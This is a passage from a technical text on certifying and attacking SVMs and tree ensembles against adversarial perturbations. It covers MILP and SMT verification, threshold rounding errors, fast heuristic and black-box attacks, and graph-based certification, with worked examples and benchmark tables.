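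The class of a new input x is then the sign of Σ yᵢk(xᵢ, x), the sum of all the training labels weighted by their similarity to x. Flipping a label reverses the sign of its term, so the attacker does best by flipping the labels of the largest terms that support the current class. Suppose the terms are 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, which add up to 1.4. Flipping the first lowers the total to 0.4, and then flipping one of the 0.4s lowers it to −0.4. The prediction therefore survives any single flip, but some pairs of flips change it.

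This was fast enough for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training. Some test predictions were correct and certified against up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set. The kernel matches the behaviour of an infinitely wide neural network, so the certificate also applies to such a network, but it is only approximate for networks of finite width.

The SVM worked from features that a separate network had extracted from the photographs without using any labels. The certificate assumes that the attacker has not tampered with the photographs themselves. A small C can also reduce accuracy, though Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy on clean data remained competitive.

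## Computing the nearest adversarial example for a tree ensemble exactly

A tree ensemble divides the input space into finitely many boxes and gives every point in a box the same score. An exact search can therefore find the nearest box with a different class and measure the distance to it, which a curved SVM boundary doesn't allow. The search is trivial for a single tree but can take hours for an ensemble of hundreds.

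### One tree

Each leaf has a leaf box, the region of inputs that reach it. The tests on the path to the leaf set the sides of the box. A small tree adapted from Kantchelian and colleagues first tests whether x₁ ≤ 2. If so, it then tests whether x₁ ≤ 1; otherwise, it tests whether x₂ ≤ 1. The input (1.6, 3) passes the first test but fails x₁ ≤ 1, so it reaches leaf B.

| Leaf | Box | Output | Change needed | L∞ distance |
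|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ ≤ 1 | −2 | x₁ down 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 1 < x₁ ≤ 2 | +1 | none | 0 |
| C | x₁ > 2, x₂ ≤ 1 | −1 | x₁ up 0.4, x₂ down 2 | 2 |
| D | x₁ > 2, x₂ > 1 | +2 | x₁ up 0.4 | 0.4 |

To move the input into a box, we shift each feature outside the box's range to the nearer edge and leave the others unchanged. Leaf D is the closest, but its output has the same sign as B's. The nearest leaf of the other class is A, so r* is 0.6.

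Chen and colleagues do this in a single pass through the tree:

1. Start at the root with a distance of 0.
2. At each split, keep the same distance for a child whose box still contains the input's value of the tested feature. For the other child, take the larger of the current distance and the gap between that value and the nearest edge of the child's box.
3. At each leaf of a different class, keep the distance if it is the smallest so far.

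The pass visits each node at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree. For L1 or L2, the program must also store the change to each feature, because a second test on the same feature replaces the earlier change instead of adding to it. The published pseudocode should initialize the smallest distance to infinity instead of 0, because a minimum distance that starts at 0 would never change.

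### Why several trees are harder

Now take three trees:

- Tree 1 gives −2 if x₁ ≤ 0.5, otherwise +1.
- Tree 2 gives +1 if x₁ ≤ 0.3, otherwise −2.
- Tree 3 gives 0 if x₂ ≤ 0.6, otherwise +1.5.

The input (0.4, 0.4) scores −2 − 2 + 0 = −4, so its class is −1. Moving x₁ by about 0.1 can raise the output of either tree 1 or tree 2 to +1. Raising both would bring the total to +2, but no input does this, because tree 1 outputs +1 only when x₁ is above 0.5 and tree 2 only when x₁ is at or below 0.3. A combination of leaves is possible only if all their boxes share a point.

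The three thresholds divide the inputs into six cells, with these scores:

| | x₁ ≤ 0.3 | 0.3 < x₁ ≤ 0.5 | x₁ > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ > 0.6 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.5 |
| x₂ ≤ 0.6 | −1 | −4 | −1 |

The attacker has to reach one of the two upper corners, which means moving x₁ by 0.1 and x₂ by 0.2. So r* is 0.2 in L∞, 0.3 in L1, √(0.01 + 0.04) ≈ 0.22 in L2, and 2 in L0.

Zhang and colleagues point out that once the leaves are known, measuring the distance from an input to their shared box takes time proportional to the number of features. The problem is hard because there are so many combinations of leaves. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Most are impossible, but a program still has to rule them out.

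Listing the cells is practical when there are very few features. Two features with 100 thresholds each give 101 × 101 = 10,201 cells. Chen and colleagues prove that the running time is polynomial whenever the number of features is fixed. But a single threshold on each pixel of a 784-pixel image gives 2⁷⁸⁴ cells.

### NP-completeness

Kantchelian and colleagues show that the problem is hard in the worst case by turning a standard logic problem, 3-SAT, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

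The construction uses one feature per variable, with a value above 0.5 meaning "true", and one tree per clause. Each tree tests the variables in its clause. The clause is false on exactly one path, whose leaf outputs minus the number of clauses. Every other leaf outputs +1.

Take two clauses, "A or B or C" and "not A or not B or C".

- If A and B are true and C is false, the first clause holds and the second fails. The score is 1 − 2 = −1.
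- If A is true and B and C are false, both clauses hold and the score is 2.

One false clause outweighs all the true ones, so the score is positive only if the whole formula is satisfied. An input with a negative score is easy to find by making any one clause false. An attacker with an unlimited budget can change that input's class exactly when the formula has a solution, so deciding whether an attack exists is NP-hard. Because a proposed attack can be checked quickly by running the model, the problem is NP-complete.

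A polynomial-time method for every tree ensemble would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which would mean that P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that P = NP, but nobody has settled the question, so NP-completeness rules out such a method only if P ≠ NP. Even then, exact verification might not need exponential time, since some running times lie between polynomial and exponential.

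The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, would have supported the stronger claim. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0, where n is the number of variables. The construction above has one feature per variable, so under this hypothesis exact verification needs time exponential in the number of features.

In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that, for every c > 0, takes less than 2^(cn) time once n is large enough. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation. An internal Claude model found the core of that refutation without human input. Both results come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

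Exact verification has not become easier as a result. In a post on the blog Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow stresses that the consequences people drew from the hypothesis may still be true, though the hypothesis no longer supports them. The new algorithm covers 3-SAT and its relatives but not NP problems in general, because translating other problems into 3-SAT can add too many variables. One of Fortnow's examples is Subset Sum, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. Adding up the leaf values of a tree ensemble is a similar task.

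The algorithm also has no practical use. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), predicts that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the technique used in practical SAT solvers.

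### The mixed-integer program

The problem is hard in the worst case, but the ensembles people train may not be hard to analyse. Kantchelian and colleagues translate the search for r* into a MILP and give it to a general-purpose solver. The solver sets the result of every threshold test, and the altered input follows from those results.

**Predicate variables.** Each distinct test gets a variable that is 1 if the altered input passes and 0 if it fails. The three-tree example needs p₁ for x₁ ≤ 0.3, p₂ for x₁ ≤ 0.5 and p₃ for x₂ ≤ 0.6. Trees that contain the same test share its variable. An input that passes a lower threshold must also pass a higher one on the same feature, so

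p₁ ≤ p₂

This rules out p₁ = 1 with p₂ = 0, the impossible combination from before. A feature with ten thresholds needs nine such inequalities.

**Leaf variables.** Each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the altered input reaches it and 0 otherwise. Going back to the four-leaf tree, let A, B, C and D be its leaf variables, and let s, t and u stand for the tests x₁ ≤ 2, x₁ ≤ 1 and x₂ ≤ 1. The constraints are

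A + B + C + D = 1
A + B = s
A ≤ t ≤ 1 − B
C ≤ u ≤ 1 − D

If s = 1 and t = 0, the third line forces A to be 0, the second makes B equal to 1, and the first sets C and D to 0. The second line is an equation because every input reaches the root, while the lower tests have inequalities because an input may bypass them. For instance, when s = 1, C and D are 0 and this tree doesn't constrain u.

Only the predicate variables have to be declared as integers, so the solver has fewer variables to branch on. Once they are 0 or 1, the constraints force the leaf variables to be 0 or 1 too. The encoding also avoids numerical bounds like the −0.9 and 1.9 in the ReLU example, which can make a MILP slow to solve if they are loose.

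**The changed decision.** The score is the sum of each leaf's output times its variable. In a tree with one split, the leaf variables are just p and 1 − p, so the score in the three-tree example simplifies to

0.5 + 3p₁ − 3p₂ − 1.5p₃ ≥ 0

At the original input, p₁ = 0 and p₂ = p₃ = 1, which gives −4. Since p₁ cannot exceed p₂, the constraint holds only if p₃ = 0 and p₁ = p₂. The two assignments that satisfy this are the upper corners of the table.

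With several classes, the constraint requires another class's score to reach the current class's score. The solver runs once for each other class, and r* is the smallest result.

**The objective.** Each feature contributes the distance from its original value to the nearer edge of the interval it moves to, or 0 if it stays in its original interval. The contribution of x₁ is 0.1 if it moves above 0.5, 0 if it stays between 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.1 if it moves to 0.3 or below. The expression 0.1 − 0.1p₂ + 0.1p₁ gives these values. For L2 the distances are squared, and for L0 each contribution is either 0 or 1.

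| Distance | Quantity to minimise | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0.1 − 0.1p₂ + 0.1p₁) + (0.2 − 0.2p₃) | 0.3 |
| L2 | (0.01 − 0.01p₂ + 0.01p₁) + (0.04 − 0.04p₃) | 0.05, whose square root is about 0.22 |
| L0 | (1 − p₂ + p₁) + (1 − p₃) | 2 |
| L∞ | r, where r is at least as large as each bracket in the L1 row | 0.2 |

The published equations for the general weights contain two errors. Part of the list is off by one index, and a small correction for thresholds, described below, has the wrong sign. The weights in the paper's worked example are correct.

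### How the solver finds the minimum

A MILP solver first lets the predicate variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy and gives a lower bound on r*. In the example under L∞, it can set p₁ = p₂ and p₃ = 1/3, which gives a bound of 0.2 × 2/3, or about 0.133. It then branches on p₃. If p₃ = 1, the score cannot reach zero. If p₃ = 0, r must be at least 0.2, and p₁ = p₂ = 1 achieves this, so the minimum is 0.2.

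The fractional bound is often much weaker than this. On the boosted classifier of handwritten 2s and 6s, Chen and colleagues found that it averaged 0.016, while the exact value averaged 0.057. The solver has to close that gap by branching. *Tight Mixed-Integer Optimization Formulations for Prescriptive Trees* (2023) tests other encodings with tighter fractional bounds and reports a large improvement when there are few features but a smaller one when there are many. Images have many features, so they would benefit less, even though the search on them is already slow.

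In Chen and colleagues' tests, average MILP times ranged from 9 milliseconds for an ensemble of four trees to 68 minutes for one of 300, so they built a faster certifier. Kantchelian and colleagues computed exact distances for a standard boosted model with 1,000 trees and used them to rank tree ensembles as easier to fool than the other models they tried. On a hardened ensemble, however, the solver had not finished after a day. They instead gave it a starting solution from a fast attack and reported the best solution it found within an hour, which gives only an upper bound on r*.

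### Adding rules to the program

Many limits on the attacker are easy to include. If a feature cannot change, its predicate variables keep their original values. If it can only rise, a test x ≤ τ that fails on the original input will still fail, so variables that start at 0 stay at 0.

One-hot encoded categories need one equation. Suppose a form offers three loan purposes, and let pᵢ stand for the test that column i is at most 0.5. Only the chosen purpose's column fails its test, so

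p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 2

Switching from one purpose to another changes two columns, so plain L0 counts it as two changes. Giving each purpose column a weight of one half corrects this. Kantchelian and colleagues' L0 objective allows a different weight for every feature.

Rules that link numerical features take more work to encode, because the predicate variables record only which interval a feature falls in. The program needs the feature values as additional variables, constrained to agree with the tests. In the three-tree example, suppose valid inputs must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. An attack just beyond (0.5, 0.6) violates this rule, but one just above (0.3, 0.6) satisfies it, so r* stays the same. If the limit were 0.8, both would be invalid and the attacker would have to lower x₁ further. The objective must measure the actual change in the features, because the nearest edge of the interval may violate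 the rule.

### SMT encodings

A verifier that only has to check whether an adversarial example exists within a given perturbation budget doesn't need to minimize the distance. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* points out that this yes-or-no problem may be much easier than finding the minimum. It suits satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which extend SAT solvers to formulas that contain arithmetic. An SMT solver either finds values that satisfy a formula or proves that none exist.

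Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, introduced an SMT-based verifier called VeriGB. For tree 1 of the example, its formula would be

(x₁ ≤ 0.5 and w₁ = −2) or (x₁ > 0.5 and w₁ = 1)

where w₁ is the tree's output. In a deeper tree, each bracket lists all the tests on the path to one leaf. The full formula requires this for every tree, and adds that each feature stays within ε of its original value and that the class changes. If nothing satisfies the formula, the input is robust.

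VeriGB first deletes every leaf that no input within the budget can reach. With ε = 0.15, x₂ cannot exceed 0.55, so tree 3 must output 0. An attack would then need trees 1 and 2 both to output +1, which requires x₁ to be both above 0.5 and at most 0.3. The solver finds that this is impossible, which certifies the input. With ε = 0.25, the solver could return (0.3, 0.61), which scores 0.5.

For a model with several classes, VeriGB runs a separate query for each rival class in parallel and stops the rest once one finds an adversarial example. It used the solver Z3 with a limit of ten minutes per input. The table shows its results for three models of 100 trees each on 200 MNIST images, when each pixel could change by one grey level out of 255.

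| Maximum depth | Accuracy | Certified | Attack found | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4% | 39.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 97% | 29% | 29.5% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 97.3% | 15% | 25% | 60% |

The deepest of the three models could be the most robust or the least, because most of its inputs are undecided. A comparison with almost no timeouts is more informative. Among models with about 96% accuracy, one with 100 trees of depth 4 had 53% of its images certified, and one with 18 trees of depth 20 had 27.5%. Timeouts left 3% of the first model's images undecided and none of the second's, so shallow trees were clearly more robust in this test. Even for large models, only about 1% of queries on traffic-sign images timed out, so size was not always an obstacle.

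Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, instead writes the trees as nested if-then-else expressions, also for Z3. Kumar notes that the solver is certain to finish because these formulas contain only linear arithmetic over real numbers and logical connectives. The method is therefore complete, but there is no useful limit on how long it takes. Kumar also cites a framework that combines MILP with SMT and handles ensembles of 800 trees, though for the related problem of how sensitive a model is to chosen features.

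An SMT solver does not compute r* directly, so finding it takes a binary search over budgets. SMT is more precise than MILP, though, because Z3 handles fractions and strict inequalities exactly, while MILP solvers work with rounded numbers and cannot express strict inequalities.

### Errors at thresholds

An attack on a tree ensemble typically ends right beside a threshold, where small discrepancies between the verifier and the model can reverse the result.

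The nearest attack can depend on whether a split tests x < τ or x ≤ τ. Kantchelian and colleagues use x < τ, as does XGBoost, while Chen and colleagues use x ≤ τ, as does scikit-learn. In the three-tree example, the input (0.3, 0.61) scores 0.5. If tree 2 tested x₁ < 0.3 instead of x₁ ≤ 0.3, the same input would score −2.5 and the attack would fail. With whole-number features, the choice of test can change the required perturbation by a full unit. A count of 5 must fall by 2 to pass the test x ≤ 3, but by 3 to pass x < 3.

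Einziger and colleagues define robustness for changes smaller than ε, but their formula also allows changes equal to ε. If a pixel takes whole grey levels and ε is 3, the definition allows a change of at most 2, while the formula allows up to 3.

Because the tests are strict, the minimum may also be unattainable. In the example, x₂ has to exceed 0.6, so no attack exists at an L∞ distance of exactly 0.2, although one exists at every larger distance. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore step past the threshold by a guard value of 10⁻⁴, which would put the attack at x₂ = 0.6001 and r* at 0.2001.

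That is harmless here, but not always. On a web-spam dataset, Chen and colleagues measured an average r* of 0.00076, and a guard of 10⁻⁴ would be 13% of that. The guard can also push the input past another tree's threshold, such as one at 0.60005, and into a different cell from the one the solver chose. An extremely small guard can fail too, because single-precision numbers near 0.6 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart and a smaller change can be lost in rounding. The most precise choice is the next number the model's own format can represent.

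Ties cause another error. Kantchelian and colleagues assign class +1 only if the score is above zero, but their MILP accepts a score of exactly zero as a successful attack on class −1. If tree 3 gave +1 instead of +1.5, the highest possible score in the example would be 0. The MILP would report an attack at 0.2, even though no input receives class +1. Ties are more likely for trees than for SVMs because a tree ensemble's score takes only finitely many values. For example, a forest of 100 trees that each cast one vote can easily split 50–50.

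For several classes, Einziger and colleagues suggest breaking ties by class index, but their parallel queries check only whether a rival class scores strictly higher. The queries would therefore miss an attack that ends in a tie the rival wins by index.

MILP solvers also accept solutions that violate constraints very slightly. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, a score of −0.00005 would pass as "at least 0". Kantchelian and colleagues chose their guard to match the solver's tolerance. The model's own rounding, which varies with the number format and the order of additions, can also change the sign of a score very close to zero. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's verifier VoTE, described in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), therefore uses the same number format and order of operations as the library that runs the model, adding up the trees' outputs before dividing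 by the number of trees.

Running the deployed model on the altered input easily exposes a false attack, but a false certificate is harder to catch. A verifier should therefore make attacks slightly easier by enlarging the budget a little and counting any score above, say, −0.001 as a changed decision. If the solver still proves that no attack exists, errors smaller than those margins cannot have produced the certificate.

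## Attacking large tree ensembles quickly

The exact program can take about an hour per input on an ensemble of 300 trees, so attacking thousands of inputs requires a faster search, even if it may miss the nearest attack.

### Changing one feature at a time

Kantchelian and colleagues designed their fast attack to keep the L0 distance, the number of features changed, as small as possible. At each step, the attack changes the one feature that moves the score furthest towards the other class, and it stops once the predicted class changes.

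Finding that feature is the slow part. An ensemble of 1,000 trees with 15 tests each has about 15,000 thresholds that the attack could try to cross. Checking each one by running every tree, at four tests per tree, takes about 60 million tests per step.

Symbolic prediction finds the best change in one pass over the trees. It walks down every branch that the input could reach with at most one changed feature. At each leaf it records which feature must change, to what range, and how much the tree's output changes. For example, the four-leaf tree from before tests x₁ ≤ 2 and then either x₁ ≤ 1 or x₂ ≤ 1. The input (1.6, 3) reaches leaf B, whose output is +1.

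- Leaf A needs x₁ ≤ 1 and changes the output by −3.
- Leaf D needs x₁ > 2 and changes the output by +1.
- Leaf C needs both x₁ > 2 and x₂ ≤ 1, so the walk abandons that branch.

For each feature and range, the program then adds up the changes from all the trees, and it picks the best total. In the three-tree example, the input (0.4, 0.4) scores −4. Moving x₁ to 0.3 or above 0.5 adds 3, and moving x₂ above 0.6 adds 1.5. The attack changes x₁ first, which brings the score to −1, and then x₂, which brings it to 0.5. The exact L0 minimum is also two features.

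For the ensemble of 1,000 trees, one pass visits at most 31,000 nodes, and the program then sorts the results. The saving is closer to a factor equal to the number of trees than to the exponential saving Kantchelian and colleagues describe. They used the method to generate more than 11 million examples for adversarial boosting, a way of training trees to resist attack.

The greedy choice can change more features than necessary. Suppose the score is −2.5, and changing each of features 1, 2 and 3 adds 1. Features 4 and 5 add 4 if both change, but nothing if only one does. The attack changes the first three features, although changing the other two would have been enough. It also doesn't account for how far each feature moves, so it estimates r* poorly under L1, L2 or L∞.

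### Moving from leaf to leaf

The leaf-tuple attack by Zhang and colleagues works for those three distances. It represents an input by the list of leaves the input reaches, one per tree. The attack starts from an adversarial example that may be far from the original input. At each step, it considers every possible list that differs from the current one in one leaf, discards those with the same class as the original input, and moves to the one closest to that input. It stops when no such move brings it closer.

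Suppose tree 1 outputs −2 for x₁ up to 1, +2 from there to 2, −2 from there to 3, and +2 above 3. Tree 2 outputs −1 for x₂ up to 1 and +1 above that. The original input is (0, 0), which scores −3, and the attack starts from (4, 2), which scores 3. Measuring in L2, and ignoring the tiny extra step past each threshold:

1. The nearest point with the same leaves as (4, 2) is (3, 1), at a distance of 3.16.
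2. Changing tree 2's leaf would allow (3, 0), at a distance of 3. Changing tree 1's leaf to the range from 1 to 2 allows (1, 1), at 1.41. Both are adversarial, so the attack takes (1, 1).
3. Changing tree 2's leaf now allows (1, 0), which scores 1 and is at a distance of 1.
4. The only closer option is x₁ ≤ 1, which scores −3. The attack stops at 1, which is r*.

The second step jumped over the strip where x₁ is between 2 and 3. Every input in that strip belongs to class −1, so a search that follows the decision boundary in small steps could get stuck at (3, 0). The jump works only because no other tree splits x₁ between 2 and 3. If a third tree had a threshold at 2.5, its current leaf would keep x₁ above 2.5, and the attack would have to change that leaf as well. Moves are therefore short in a large ensemble. On MNIST, the attack made about 159 moves per image.

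Each move is fast because the attack doesn't examine every tree. The current point can get closer to the original only by crossing a side of its box, so only the trees whose thresholds form those sides matter. For each of these trees, the attack intersects the other trees' leaf boxes and keeps that tree's leaves that overlap the intersection. On MNIST, this left about 368 candidates per move, and checking them all took about as much computation as running the model once.

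The attack can still stop too early. It stops when every single-leaf change that would bring the example closer to the original input would also reduce the margin by which it is misclassified by more than the whole margin. Making several of those changes together would reduce the margin even more, so Zhang and colleagues can prove that no combination of them works. But a closer attack may need another change that first increases the margin without reducing the distance, and the search does not look for those. To reduce the risk of stopping early, they start from 20 random adversarial examples and, after the search stops, slightly change some features at random to see whether it can continue.

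They also tested two other sets of moves on MNIST, this time without the random nudges. Moving one feature at a time across the nearest threshold got stuck at an average L2 distance of 0.229, compared with 0.108 for the leaf-tuple attack. Trying every leaf of every tree reached 0.081 but took about 23 times as long.

The table gives average L∞ distances and times per input for ordinarily trained boosted trees, with features scaled from 0 to 1.

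| Dataset | Exact r* | Leaf-tuple attack | Exact time | Leaf-tuple time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.222 | 0.235 | 0.013 s | 0.001 s |
| diabetes | 0.056 | 0.059 | 0.084 s | 0.002 s |
| ijcnn | 0.031 | 0.033 | 6.6 s | 0.007 s |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 0.065 | 0.097 | 28.7 s | 0.222 s |
| MNIST, ten classes | 0.014 | 0.029 | 375 s | 0.237 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 | 0.028 | 15 min | 0.370 s |
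| webspam | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 27.5 s | 0.051 s |
| covtype (forest types) | 0.028 | 0.032 | 10 min | 0.038 s |
| HIGGS (particle collisions) | 0.004 | 0.004 | 52 min | 0.036 s |

The attack was nearly exact on most of the tabular data but overestimated r* by a factor of about two on the ten-class image models. This factor is approximate because the exact averages for the four slowest datasets come from only 50 inputs, while the attack's averages come from 500. The attack did better on random forests, where its average L2 distances were at most 7% above the minimum on all nine datasets.

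### Attacks that see only labels

An attacker may be able to query a model without seeing its trees. HopSkipJump, a widely used attack, needs only the predicted class. It starts from an adversarial example, uses binary search to find the decision boundary between that example and the original input, and queries random points nearby to estimate which way the boundary faces. It then steps in that direction and searches again.

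This procedure is poorly suited to tree ensembles because their boundaries have flat faces and sharp corners, often with strips of the original class in the way. Chen and colleagues ran a similar label-only attack on boosted trees and compared its average L∞ distances with the exact values. They also tested trees trained with a method meant to increase robustness.

| Dataset | Training | Label-only attack | Exact r* | Overestimate |
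|---|---|---|---|---|
| webspam | ordinary | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 36 times |
| webspam | robust | 0.048 | 0.015 | 3.2 times |
| MNIST | ordinary | 0.070 | 0.011 | 6.4 times |
| MNIST | robust | 0.367 | 0.264 | 1.4 times |
| breast-cancer | ordinary | 0.221 | 0.210 | 1.05 times |
| breast-cancer | robust | 0.404 | 0.400 | 1.01 times |

(The exact MNIST values are averages over 50 images; the other averages cover up to 500 inputs.)

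These attacks also distort comparisons between models, because the size of the error depends on the model. Robust training made the webspam model about 20 times as hard to fool according to the exact values, but less than twice as hard according to the attack. On MNIST, the estimated factor is 5 and the true factor is 24.

The choice of distance measure also matters. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on MNIST under L1, SignOPT, another label-only attack, found adversarial examples at an average distance of 22.8, where the exact minimum was 0.207. The leaf-tuple attack averaged 0.341.

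Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues (2025) present a more recent label-only attack in *Boundary on the Table*. It ranks features by their SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributes to a prediction, and changes influential features first. Once the class changes, it uses binary search to get closer to the boundary and then moves features back towards their original values. The attack reached its target class on more than 95% of inputs in all five datasets when tested on XGBoost, CatBoost (another boosting program) and random forests.

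This is weak evidence about robustness, because the results do not include the size of the changes. Some of the "successful" attacks may also have produced correct predictions, because changing the input can change the correct answer in two of the datasets. One classifies finished games of noughts and crosses, where an attack can change a square, and the other records whether a balance tips left or right, where an attack can change a weight. SHAP values also normally come from the model's scores. An attacker who sees only labels could compute cruder ones, but would need extra queries.

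### Attacks that see scores

Scores give an attacker more information than labels alone, provided the attack does not treat them as a smooth function. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing one feature slightly and measuring the effect on the loss, which is computed from the scores, but on a tree ensemble that effect is usually zero. Square Attack makes larger random changes and keeps those that increase the loss. Cube, which Andriushchenko and Hein designed for trees, is similar. It moves a few random features to the limit of the L∞ budget and keeps the change if the model becomes less confident. On MNIST, the adversarial examples Cube found were at an average distance of 0.056, compared with 0.117 for HopSkipJump, which uses only labels.

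*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) compared three of these attacks on classifiers that detect phishing pages and network intrusions (the UNSW-NB15 dataset). The table shows accuracy averaged over L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Data and model | No attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
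| Phishing, random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Intrusions, random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| Intrusions, XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |

ZOO had almost no effect on the XGBoost phishing detector, even though it made 980 queries per budget to Square Attack's 150. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps did not help. Testing only with ZOO would suggest that XGBoost was the more robust model on the phishing data, but Square Attack shows the opposite. On the intrusion data, HopSkipJump and Square Attack also lead to opposite conclusions about which model is more robust.

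HopSkipJump might have done better with more queries. Rajhans and Khawarev allowed 20 random points per direction estimate, while Zhang and colleagues used at least 100. The attacks also did not enforce the constraints that real network records satisfy. Without exact distances, nobody can tell how many adversarial examples Square Attack missed.

### Attacking the same ensemble many times

Measuring robust accuracy means attacking one model thousands of times, and most attacks start from scratch for each input. Cascioli and colleagues noticed that successful attacks on one ensemble keep changing the same few features. They generated 10,000 adversarial examples each for an MNIST model and a webspam model. For each model, fewer than a tenth of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples.

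Their method finds these features and fixes the values of the rest. It can then remove branches from the trees, as in the loan example, where age was fixed.

1. Attack 100 inputs in the usual way and count how often each feature changes.
2. Select the 5% of features that change most often. Attack another 100 inputs using only those, and run the full search whenever the restricted one fails.
3. Count how often the restricted search wrongly concluded that no attack existed. If the counts don't show with 90% confidence that this happens less than 25% of the time, select 10% of the features and test again, then 20%, then 30%. If that is still not enough, settle for 40%.
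4. Use the selected features for all the remaining inputs.

The restricted search can miss attacks that require changing the frozen features. The quick version of the method stops there, while the safe version runs the full search whenever the restricted one finds no attack. The safe version is therefore guaranteed to find an attack within the budget whenever the full search would.

Cascioli and colleagues tested the quick and safe versions on ten datasets and three kinds of tree ensemble. They combined each version with the exact program and with Veritas, a heuristic search by Devos and colleagues that looks for the combination of leaves within the budget that most favours the wrong class. The quick version was 9 times as fast as the full search on average and 36 times as fast at best. The safe version was 4 times as fast on average and 21 times as fast at best. For 10,000 MNIST images and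 an XGBoost model, the exact program took 23.9 minutes, the quick version 3.4 minutes and the safe version 4.7 minutes.

The quick version wrongly reported that no attack existed for 7.5% of inputs on average, and for 17.1% in the worst case. These figures exclude searches that ran out of time. The quick version's worst result overall was on a random forest trained on vehicle data, where it found 67.3% of the attacks that the full search found.

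The safe version preserves robust accuracy at a fixed budget but not r*, because it accepts the attack found by the restricted search even if a closer one exists that uses other features. On the MNIST model, the average distance rose from 0.006 with the exact program to 0.020. The method also brought no consistent gain on datasets with fewer than 25 features, and Cascioli and colleagues tested it only under L∞.

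### Choosing an attack

Someone who owns the model can read its trees, so they have little reason to use a label-only attack except to imitate an outsider. The exact program is worth trying on a few inputs first, because the number of trees does not reliably predict its running time. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it took 29 seconds per image on 1,000 shallow trees for telling 2s from 6s, but 52 minutes per input on 300 deeper trees for particle collisions.

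If the exact program is too slow, the choice depends on what the evaluator wants to measure:

- **Fewest changed features (L0):** the greedy search with symbolic prediction.
- **Smallest L1, L2 or L∞ distance:** the leaf-tuple attack, from several starting points.
- **Robust accuracy at a fixed L∞ budget:** Veritas, with the safe version of feature selection if there are many inputs and more than about 25 features.

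Cascioli and colleagues found that Veritas was 25 to 60 times faster than the leaf-tuple attack, with the same success rate. But Veritas searches for the most confident mistake within the budget, not the nearest one. With a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, its adversarial examples were 0.289 away on average, while the true minimum distance averaged 0.006. Estimating r* with Veritas therefore requires a binary search over budgets.

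If an evaluator doesn't have access to the trees, Square Attack or Cube is the better choice when the model returns scores, and HopSkipJump with a generous number of queries is better when it returns only labels. An evaluator who has the trees can check any of these attacks by running the exact program on about 50 inputs and comparing the distances. A comparison of two models should include this check for both, since an attack that is accurate on one may be very inaccurate on the other.

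## Certifying large tree ensembles

To certify an input, a verifier bounds the highest score that any permitted change can produce. If the predicted class is −1 and this score is below zero, no attack exists within the budget. Finding the highest score exactly can take as long as solving the mixed-integer program (MILP), but an overestimate is enough if it is below zero. A binary search over budgets then gives a lower bound on r*.

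### Turning leaves into a graph

Chen and colleagues represent the ensemble as a graph:

1. Draw a node for every leaf of every tree.
2. Delete each leaf whose box contains no input within the budget.
3. Join two leaves from different trees with an edge if their boxes overlap.

An input reaches one leaf in each tree. The boxes of these leaves all contain the input, so every two of them overlap. They therefore form a clique in the graph, a set of nodes in which every two are joined by an edge.

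The method also relies on the converse, that if every pair of leaves in a set overlaps, all of them share a point. This is true because leaves are boxes, and each box covers an interval of each feature. For any one feature, the interval that starts furthest to the right overlaps all the others, so they must end beyond its starting point, and the values just past that point lie in every interval. Choosing such a value for each feature gives a point that lies in every box. The converse is false for many other shapes. For example, three thin strips can cross to form a triangle, with each pair meeting at a different corner.

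An L∞ budget is itself a box, so the common point can also lie within it. The same holds for budgets with a separate limit for each feature, but not for an L2 budget, which is a ball.

We can therefore verify the input by checking whether the graph contains a clique with one leaf from each tree and a total output above zero. In the earlier three-tree example, a budget of 0.25 keeps all six leaves. Every pair of leaves from different trees is connected except the +1 leaves of trees 1 and 2. The graph therefore has six cliques containing a leaf from each tree, one for each cell of the input space.

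For K trees with at most n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues show that exact verification takes time

min{O(nᴷ), O((2Kn)ᵈ)}

The term nᴷ counts every combination of one leaf per tree, and (2Kn)ᵈ limits how many cliques d-dimensional boxes can form. With K = 100 trees, n = 8 leaves per tree and d = 2 features, (2Kn)ᵈ is 1,600², or about 2.6 million, while nᴷ is 8¹⁰⁰. With hundreds of features, both terms are too large for an exact search, and the graph is useful mainly for computing bounds.

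### Three ways to bound the score

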